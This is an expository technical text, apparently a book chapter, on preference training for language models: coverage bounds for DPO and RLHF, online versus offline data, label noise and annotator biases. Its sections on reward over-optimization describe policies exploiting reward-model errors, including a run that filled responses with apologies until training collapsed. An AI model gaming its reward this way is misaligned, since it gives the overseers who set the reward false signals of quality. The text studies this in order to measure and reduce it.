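Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this difference affects how much the labelled data must cover. They assume that each method learns a reward that is accurate on average over the reference model's responses, which are also the ones in the dataset. They measure coverage by the smallest constant C for which

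$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

*Global* coverage requires this of every possible policy π, while *local* coverage requires it only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. DPO needs global coverage, but local coverage is enough for RLHF.

DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose the reference model generates only responses 1 and 2, never response 3, and DPO learns implicit rewards for the first two that are 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, both responses end up with exp(−0.01/0.1), or 90.5%, of the probability they should have, and the other 9.5% goes to response 3. If the rewards are 0.05 too low, response 3 gets 39%. Because the reference model never generates response 3, the KL divergence is infinite, so the policy has the worst possible value on the shared objective even though its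 implicit reward is nearly right on every response in the data. Song and colleagues show that IPO can fail in the same way.

RLHF avoids this because it computes the penalty on rollouts. A policy that stays at the reference model has no penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can raise the reward by at most 2R. The best policy's penalty is therefore at most 2R, and its divergence is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. The labels then only have to cover policies within that limit.

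For both methods, the shortfall on the shared objective is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward, but C can differ greatly between them. Among the 10^2500 possible texts of 500 tokens, at least one has a probability of 10^−2500 or less under the reference model. DPO's C, the global constant, is therefore at least 10^2500 if π can be any distribution, which makes its guarantee too loose to be useful in practice.

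RLHF's constant is smaller but can still be very large. A divergence of 20 allows a policy that always writes one response, even if the reference model gives that response a probability of 1 in 485 million. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the methods differ than as an estimate of either method's error. It also assumes that reward scores are bounded. Developers usually clip or normalize the scores, but a reward model with unbounded scores could lead an RLHF policy to produce response 3 as well.

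### Rollouts without scores

If rollouts help by controlling drift, a developer could use them for that alone, as Song and colleagues do in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on some labelled pairs. The current policy then generates a few responses, and the program estimates the KL divergence by comparing their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The update lowers the DPO loss and this divergence together. HyPO needs no labels for the rollouts, no reward model and no value network.

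Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarization data for one pass. With 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a KL divergence of 27, compared with 42.2% and 45 for DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. Since both methods used the same labels and no scores, these gains of four to six points come from controlling drift. HyPO still performed worse than published PPO results in a similar setup.

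They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO may therefore help on chat tasks partly by preserving abilities the model already had.

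### Early measurements of the online-offline gap

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison done at Google DeepMind. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human annotators. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these labels with the IPO loss. The online runs first used the same labels to train a preference model the same size as the policy. They then used that model to label pairs of responses sampled from the current policy, and trained the policy on those pairs with the same loss.

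At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, although the researchers varied the training settings only for the offline runs. The gap was widest on summarization and helpfulness.

To test whether online runs did better only because they included a wider range of responses, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them keeps the same responses and labels but separates each pair from the version of the policy that generated it. Slight shuffling did no harm, but training on fully shuffled pairs was little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which contains votes from a public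 chatbot comparison site, it came close to the online result.

So on most of these tasks, a preference pair was useful mainly when the policy was still generating similar responses. This is consistent with the coverage theorem. A shuffled dataset contains everything the online policy generated, but an offline policy can start generating responses unlike any in the dataset, and no pair in the dataset would correct it.

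Training offline on better responses didn't close the gap either. The win rate stayed low when Tang and colleagues built the offline dataset from the finished online policy, which wrote much better responses than the starting model. Responses close to the starting model's own worked better. These policies were small even for 2024, and a preference model judged every comparison, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about current models.

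### How fresh the responses need to be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares training runs on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that differ in how often the model generating the responses was updated. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses. In the others, the researchers updated the generating model to match the policy after every 1, 5, 10 or 100 training updates.

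For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses in all the runs, including the offline ones. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The gap between offline and online DPO therefore reflects the freshness of the responses, without the advantage that a reward model usually gives the online side. The researchers trained separate models for the two tasks:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
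|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the other two columns are chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in mathematics and by 23 and 12 points in chat. In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them every update, within the margin of error. But in chat, refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable, and refreshing every 10 gave a lower score on Arena-Hard than refreshing every 5.

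The chat scores may overstate the improvement because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher, and the policies' responses grew longer during training. The researchers tried to correct for this by using length-adjusted reward to choose the final version of each policy. Online training on chat alone also reduced the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

### When stored responses work better

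Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that fresh responses can be worse for a weak model. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored responses from UltraFeedback or new responses from the model itself. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds, so the labels followed the same preferences. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

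| Responses used | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama 3, which had already been through extensive chat training, gained three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from stored responses as from its own, but its own responses worked better after that round. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored responses in nearly every comparison, though its scores are so low that the differences mean little.

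Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, the model rarely writes a good response, so it learns little from comparing its own attempts and needs varied responses to learn what people prefer. In the second, it can write good responses and gains more from high-quality ones. To separate the effect of quality from that of freshness, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. At the start, training on the Llama 3 responses raised Zephyr's score by 5 points, while training on the stored responses raised it by 13. After one round on stored responses, a round on Llama 3 responses added 9 points, while a second round on stored responses added 3.

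To choose between training on stored responses and on the policy's own, a developer can use the preference model to compare the two on the same prompts and train on whichever kind wins more often. Zephyr's own responses won 40% of these comparisons at the start, when stored responses improved it more, and 66% after a round on stored data, when its own responses improved it more. The test gave the wrong answer after a round on Zephyr's own responses, when they won 58% of comparisons but stored responses still improved the model more. Generating and scoring a batch of rollouts for the test takes far less compute than training the model both ways.

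### Exploiting the reward model's errors

A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. A policy that learns from rollouts raises the probability of whatever scores well, so over time it produces more of the overrated responses. Over-optimization is the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

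Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

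They used two kinds of optimization. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, with no training of the policy. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R follows

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{PPO}:\; R = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

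with different values of *a* and *b* for each method and reward model. In both formulas, *a* sets the early gain and *b* determines how soon errors overtake it. As an illustration, suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and returns to its starting value at *d* = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

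For PPO, the gold score peaks where ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, so a small change in *b* can move the peak a long way. Larger reward models had a lower *b* and about the same *a*. If *a* is 1 and *b* falls from 0.33 to 0.25, the peak moves from a KL divergence of about 58 to about 400, and the highest gold score doubles from 2.5 to 5.0. These values are again only illustrative.

Using four times as many labels also gave much better results, whereas training on the same labels four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold labels little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more.

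In these experiments, the KL penalty was less useful than the coverage theorem might suggest. The gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The finding is compatible with HyPO's gains, because HyPO adds a penalty on rollouts to a method that had none.

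Random errors alone don't explain why quality falls. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1.6 points above average in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that in the normally distributed case, progress is slower than the score suggests, but higher scores still mean higher quality. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing on responses unlike those in the labelled data. Tang and colleagues observed this directly when their preference model agreed less and less with the larger one as the online policy moved away from the dataset.

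### Offline training over-optimizes too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies also get worse with too much training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on the summarization data with DPO, IPO and a third offline loss, SLiC. They used seven values of β for each and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the policies moved away from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. When β was low, the best policy usually appeared within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

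Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted these win rates well, although another simple curve in *d* fitted about equally well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimized almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO, which is consistent with its bounded target, and the largest model trained with IPO showed almost none. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't remove the decline, so the annotators' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain it.

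Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to poor responses that no annotator saw, whose probability a fixed dataset does not constrain. An offline developer can't detect the decline from training statistics, because the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had little relation to the win rate. Even offline training therefore needs some rollouts, sampled from the policy and judged, for evaluation.

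Tang and colleagues found that online and offline training both over-optimized, but online policies reached a higher peak performance before declining. Avoiding rollouts therefore does not protect against over-optimization.

### Recent remedies

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) changes offline training without adding rollouts. Early in training, one term in the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty, but only if the pairs come from the current policy. On stored pairs, this term increasingly lowers the probability of both responses as the policy moves away from the data, which raises the probability of text outside the dataset.

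Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, which gives more weight to pairs the policy is still likely to generate. They limit the ratio because a few extreme values could otherwise dominate an update. The method reduced over-optimization most when β was low, but it can't give weight to a response missing from the dataset.

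The older way to handle reward model errors when training with rollouts is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. This multiplies the compute needed for scoring, and it fails when all the models share an error. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use only one reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In GRPO and similar algorithms, a rollout's advantage is its score minus the average score of the rollouts for that prompt. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the most harmful errors are those that reverse the advantage's sign.

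Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse each sign. This distance is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}$$

where A is the advantage, h is the reward model's internal representation of the rollout and h̄ is the average representation for the group. The program multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. If two rollouts both have an advantage of 0.2 but lie 1 and 4 units from the group average, their distances are 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the first keeps 80% of its advantage and the second keeps 20%.

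SignCert-PO had the best win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, in most of the summarization and instruction-following settings that Ono and colleagues tested. It needs neither extra reward models nor the original labels. But a confident error in the reward model, such as scoring apologies far too highly, could have a large Δ and go uncorrected.

Other remedies update the reward model as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes feeding the reward model the policy's internal states during training, so it can adapt to the policy's current behaviour. Ono and colleagues also describe a 2025 method that gives more weight to old labels on responses the current policy is likely to write. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need both limits on drift and a more reliable reward. Weaker optimization leaves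 errors in the reward uncorrected, and even a more reliable reward can fail if the policy is optimized against it strongly enough.

### An error bound for labels and rollouts

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound that separates the effects of labels and rollouts. A developer estimates the objective from *n* prompts, with *K* rollouts for each, using the learned reward. The bound limits how far this estimate can be from the objective under the true reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the program clips each log ratio in the KL penalty to between −τ and τ, because a few extreme values would make the estimate noisy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

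$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right) \;+\; \mathcal{C}\,\sqrt{L} \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell-\ell^{\tau}\big|$$

The first term is the sampling error from using a limited number of prompts and rollouts. In the second term, L is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of responses annotators labelled, and 𝒞 is a coverage factor. The third term is the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio ℓ, whose clipped value is ℓ^τ. A higher τ reduces the third term but increases sampling error.

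The coverage factor 𝒞 is based on the ratio between how often the policy produces a prompt and response and how often they occur in the labelled data. It is the square root of the average squared ratio over the labelled data. Suppose 1% of labelled responses are long and 99% are short, but the policy writes long ones half the time. The average squared ratio is 0.99 × (0.5/0.99)² + 0.01 × (0.5/0.01)², or about 25, so 𝒞 is about 5. If the reward model's typical error on the labelled responses is 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.5 on the policy's responses, which is half the range of the reward.

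The table shows how different purchases would change the first two terms. It starts with 10,000 prompts and one rollout each, and assumes that β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05:

| Purchase | Sampling error | Reward error × coverage factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 0.50 |
| Three more rollouts for each prompt | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 more prompts, one rollout each | 0.030 | 0.50 |
| Four times as many labels of the same kind | 0.059 | 0.25 |
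| Fresh labels in place of half the old ones | 0.059 | 0.11 |

The fourth row assumes that four times as many labels halve the reward model's typical error. Tang, Chen and He give no formula relating the error to the number of labels. In the last row, the fresh labels are on the current policy's responses, which raises the share of long responses in the labelled data to about 25% and reduces 𝒞 to 1.15. This row assumes that the reward model is as accurate on the new mixture as on the old one.

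Rollouts reduce only the sampling error, which is already the smaller term in this example. More labels reduce L, and fresher labels reduce 𝒞. The benefit of fresher labels can also accumulate. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that coverage improves from round to round if an accurate judge labels a large enough batch from each new policy.

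The values in the table are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller. The formula holds when the developer chooses the policy before drawing the prompts and rollouts. Using those prompts and rollouts to choose the best of 100 saved versions of the policy would raise the sampling term by about 50%.

### How many rollouts per prompt

The bound also gives a rule for dividing a budget between prompts and rollouts. If every rollout costs the same and the developer can afford B of them, then *n* = B/*K*. Leaving out the constants, the sampling error becomes

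$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{K}{B}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt B}$$

Only the first part depends on *K*, and it grows with *K*, so one rollout per prompt is best. A second rollout for the same prompt reduces only the uncertainty about that prompt, while a rollout for a new prompt also reduces the uncertainty about prompts in general.

The answer changes when reading a prompt has its own cost, because the model can read it once and reuse the stored result for every rollout. With a cost of c_read per prompt and c_write per rollout, the budget is B = *n*(c_read + *K* c_write), and the sampling error is proportional to

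$$\sqrt{c_{\mathrm{read}}+K\,c_{\mathrm{write}}}\;\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *K* to zero gives c_write = c_read / *K*^(3/2), so the best number of rollouts is

$$K^* = \max\left\{1,\;\left(\frac{c_{\mathrm{read}}}{c_{\mathrm{write}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

If the prompt is a 4,000-token document, the response is 500 tokens, and reading a token costs the same as writing one, the cost ratio is 8 and the rule gives four rollouts per prompt. This reduces the sampling error by about 13% compared with one rollout for each of a larger number of prompts. If writing a token costs ten times as much as reading one, the ratio drops to 0.8 and one rollout is best again. The costs of scoring each rollout and learning from it also favor fewer rollouts per prompt.

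A refined version of the rule accounts for variance by setting *K* to about the square root of (c_read/c_write) × (variance between rollouts for one prompt / variance between prompts), with a minimum of one. If c_read and c_write are equal and the variance between rollouts for one prompt is four times the variance between prompt averages, the rule gives two rollouts per prompt.

These rules minimize the error in estimating the objective, which is a different goal from making the policy learn quickly. GRPO can't learn from one rollout per prompt, because the rollout's score would equal the group average and its advantage would be zero. Iterative DPO needs at least two responses per prompt to form a pair. In the mathematics experiments in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, GRPO didn't improve further with more than eight responses per prompt.

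Researchers study separately how many rollouts are best for learning. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats this as a question of how to divide the rollout budget among prompts per update, rollouts per prompt and the number of updates. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes giving different prompts different numbers of rollouts. Its method predicts how likely the current policy is to answer each prompt correctly, then allocates rollouts to minimize random noise in the updates within the budget.

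## How label quality changes the result

Changing the loss, adding a reward model and sampling more rollouts all rely on labels that may be wrong. Suppose annotators compare two answers about the capital of France. An annotator who prefers the longer answer but accidentally clicks on the shorter one makes a random error. If nearly all annotators pick the longer answer because it seems to show more effort, the labels have a systematic bias. If the answers differ only by a comma, the pair is uninformative because annotators have no real preference between them.

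### Random errors

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, but annotators record the opposite of their real choice 20% of the time. The share of labels for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A model fitted to these labels infers a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, when the true gap is ln 9, or 2.20. In general, an error rate *e* changes a true share *p* to *p′*, where

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

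Every preference moves towards 50%, but as long as *e* is below one half, none crosses it. The ranking survives and the gaps shrink, most of all for the strongest preferences:

| True share for A | Share of labels for A | True gap | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If 20% of the labels are wrong, the inferred gap can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however strong the true preference is. For the 90% pair at β = 0.1, these errors would make DPO raise the odds of A over B by a factor of about 35,000 instead of 3.5 billion.

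A reward model fitted to the same labels has the same smaller gaps. Consistent with this, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that moderate label noise left reward models about as accurate as before but moved their predicted probabilities towards 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, fell only from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% random label noise. In either pipeline, a developer can partly make up for smaller gaps by lowering β.

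These calculations assume many labels for each pair. Most datasets have only one, so labeling errors can average out only across similar pairs, and a model that memorizes individual labels will learn the errors too.

### One label per pair or a majority of three

A developer with money for 90,000 labels can label 90,000 pairs once each, or label 30,000 pairs three times each and keep the majority choice. If each annotator errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, which is roughly half the error rate of a single label, but each pair costs three times as much to label.

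Under a simple model it is a bad purchase. Errors shrink a preference's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, while the random scatter in a measured share falls only with the square root of the number of labels. The number of labels needed for a given precision therefore grows as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

Matching one error-free label takes about 2.8 labels at an error rate of 20% and about 1.6 at 10.4%. The 90,000 single labels, which have the 20% error rate, are therefore equivalent to about 32,400 error-free ones, and the 30,000 majority decisions, at 10.4%, to only about 18,800.

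The same comparison holds at every error rate *e*. Taking the majority of three labels triples the price of each decision but multiplies its value by (1 + 2*e* − 2*e*²)², which never exceeds 2.25.

The calculation includes only the price of labels. If pairs are expensive to produce, as when experts write the responses, repeated labels can be the better purchase. At a 20% error rate, they are better when producing a pair costs more than 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. A developer who buys three labels per pair can also train on all of them, which preserves the difference between a unanimous choice and a split one.

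### Biases that annotators share

The formula fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose they all treat a longer answer as if its reward were 1 point higher. Of two equally good answers, the longer one then wins 73% of the labels. Labelling more pairs only makes the estimate of this false gap more precise. Taking the majority of three labels per pair widens the inferred gap from 1 to 1.53 points, because the longer answer then wins 82% of the decisions.

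The bias can also reverse a ranking. A short answer that should win 60% of comparisons would win only 36%. Most labels on such pairs are wrong, so collecting more labels makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

DPO and a reward model both learn this bias, since nothing in the dataset distinguishes it from a real preference for length. Lambert's *Preference Data* lists several biases of this kind. Annotators can give too much weight to the opening of a response, or favour long answers, particular formatting, or agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct. Flattery is harder, because few developers would think to mention it in the labelling instructions.

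Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the biased comparisons. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to estimate a statistical relationship, such as that between hedging and politeness in online requests, on a fixed budget. The budget can buy correct answers to questions or cheaper judgements about which of two AI-generated answers is closer to the correct one. They show that the best budget always includes some correct answers, and that if their share is negligible, the estimate can stay wrong however much data the budget buys. This task is far simpler than training a language model, but the result still supports spending part of a label budget on judgements that someone has checked against facts.

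### Whether a reward model filters noise or spreads it

A reward model can reduce the effect of random label errors. It scores similar texts similarly, so right labels on some pairs tend to offset wrong labels on others. This is consistent with experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which the reward model did harm only when nearly half the labels were wrong.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that reward models memorize noise and that reinforcement learning then amplifies it. Their starting point is that the average training loss on an example *x* is

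$$(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\mathrm{clean}} + \rho(x)\,L_{\mathrm{noise}}$$

where ρ(x) is the chance that its label is wrong. Reducing the total loss therefore also means fitting the wrong labels, especially on examples where errors are common.

SelectiveRM, a remedy for noisy labels, compares each label with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning. It drops the labels that fit worst, up to a share the developer sets to roughly the expected noise rate. On three datasets with artificially flipped labels, it reduced the squared error of the predictions by 11% to 36% compared with ordinary training.

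The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against each reward model. Its safety scores on three benchmarks rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268, and from 0.658 to 0.684. Some of the noise therefore reaches the policy, although the effect here was modest. The setup also made memorization more likely, because the reward models were small networks that could train for up to 600 passes through the data instead of the usual one.

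Averaging doesn't remove a systematic bias, and a reward model that has learned one adds it to every new pair of rollouts it labels. Offline DPO learns the bias only from the pairs that annotators labelled. Suppose a policy's responses vary independently in quality and length, and the reward model's score is quality plus half of length, with both measured in standard deviations. The best of eight responses by this score will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.64 above it in length, and the worst will be equally far below. If iterative DPO pairs the two, the preferred response will on average be 1.27 standard deviations longer than the rejected one.

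### Losses that allow for errors

Two simple changes to DPO use an estimate ε of the error rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, so the policy never aims for certainty. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the expected effect of the errors. With L(A, B) for the ordinary DPO loss when A is the recorded winner, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives its loss as

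$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A,B) - \varepsilon\,L(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When the label error rate ε is 20%, each pair contributes 1.33 times the loss for its recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. This equals the loss on error-free labels, on average over the random label errors.

For the pair with a true preference of 90%, rDPO restores the inferred gap from 1.05 to 2.20. But it can't restore the lost information, and its division by 1 − 2ε magnifies the scatter from having few labels. cDPO instead shrinks the gap to 0.59, because it pulls the 74% share of labels further towards 50%, to 64%.

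Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it for two passes on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, reversing up to 30% of the labels at random, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true rate of reversal. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the unreversed labels, so 50 means equally good:

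| Loss | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The order of the first three fits the calculation above. The last two methods judge each pair separately. PLC-DPO uses the policy's own ranking to estimate whether a pair is correctly labelled, reversed or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses. RW-DPO, which Luo and his co-authors propose, gives each pair a weight *w* and models the probability of the recorded label as

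$$\tfrac12 + \left(w-\tfrac12\right)m$$

where *m* runs from −1, when the policy firmly contradicts the label, to 1, when it firmly agrees. A weight of 1 trusts the label, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the contradiction is strong.

Both methods held up as label errors increased, but perhaps not because they found the errors. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance would predict. RW-DPO was more accurate, but it detected only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half of the pairs it flagged were labeled correctly. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. The original labels may already contain errors, or both methods may keep the policy from fitting any label too closely. The experiments used only one small model and one automatic judge, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

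Some label errors cannot be found, even by a judge who knows the true reward gap. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be right or reversed, such a judge will misclassify it with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|), which is 10% for a pair with a true preference of 90% and 40% for a pair with a true preference of 60%.

Errors that depend on the response are harder to correct than random ones. Luo and colleagues simulated label errors tied to an irrelevant feature of the examples and measured the angle between the learned and true directions of preference. The angle was 0.15 with correct labels, but with these errors it was 0.59 for both DPO and rDPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO, so no method came close to undoing the bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to response length. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong, Dr. DPO, a loss designed for noisy labels,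 ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating the chance that each example's label is wrong. This can help if the developer knows roughly what causes the errors, but the correction will be wrong if the developer models those errors incorrectly.

### Choosing informative pairs

If people prefer one response 55% of the time, even careful annotators will choose the less popular one 45% of the time. By the same formula, establishing which response people prefer takes about 64 times as many labels at 55% as at 90%. With only one label, neither DPO nor a reward model can distinguish such a pair from one with a clear preference.

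Removing weak pairs can improve training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked the pairs in a dataset by preference strength and found that the weakest 20% made the reward model worse on test data. Reversing the labels on those pairs improved the reward model, so many of them were probably mislabelled rather than evenly matched. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learned faster from consistently clear pairs than from ambiguous ones.

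A developer can also ask which of two response pairs has the clearer winner. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses these judgements to require a larger implicit reward gap in the clearer pair, so annotators don't have to give numerical grades. Training took 1.24 times as long as with DPO for the same number of updates.

In a comparison of two ways to select pairs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, giving every pair equal representation led to the highest accuracy at predicting labels, about 8 percentage points above the nearest alternative. Letting clear pairs appear more often led to better responses. Higher accuracy on weak preferences can reduce accuracy on strong ones, which seems to matter more for the quality of the policy's writing. A developer who compares datasets only by how well a model predicts held-out labels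 could therefore pick one that leads to worse responses.

Selection can also be applied to individual tokens. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) applied DPO only to the 40% of tokens on which the policy differed most from a better-trained reference model, in the direction of the label. With a reference model of the same size, a 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 17.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 16.6% under ordinary DPO. A 33-billion-parameter reference model raised the win rate to 26.9%, but a larger reference model also adds knowledge that isn't in the labels.

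### Curating 40 million pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest published test of how much careful data selection can improve reward models. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used the best of them to train eight reward models.

The first stage combined people and AI. For each pair, an AI model described the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what users would want from a response, and how to judge this particular case. Annotators checked these notes and chose the better response. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. They could consult AI models, but the final decision had to be their own. The team then repeated a loop eight times:

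1. They trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair, a program retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. It took eight if the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly, and fewer the more confident a correct ranking was.
3. Several AI models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the program combined their answers. Annotators added more human labels.

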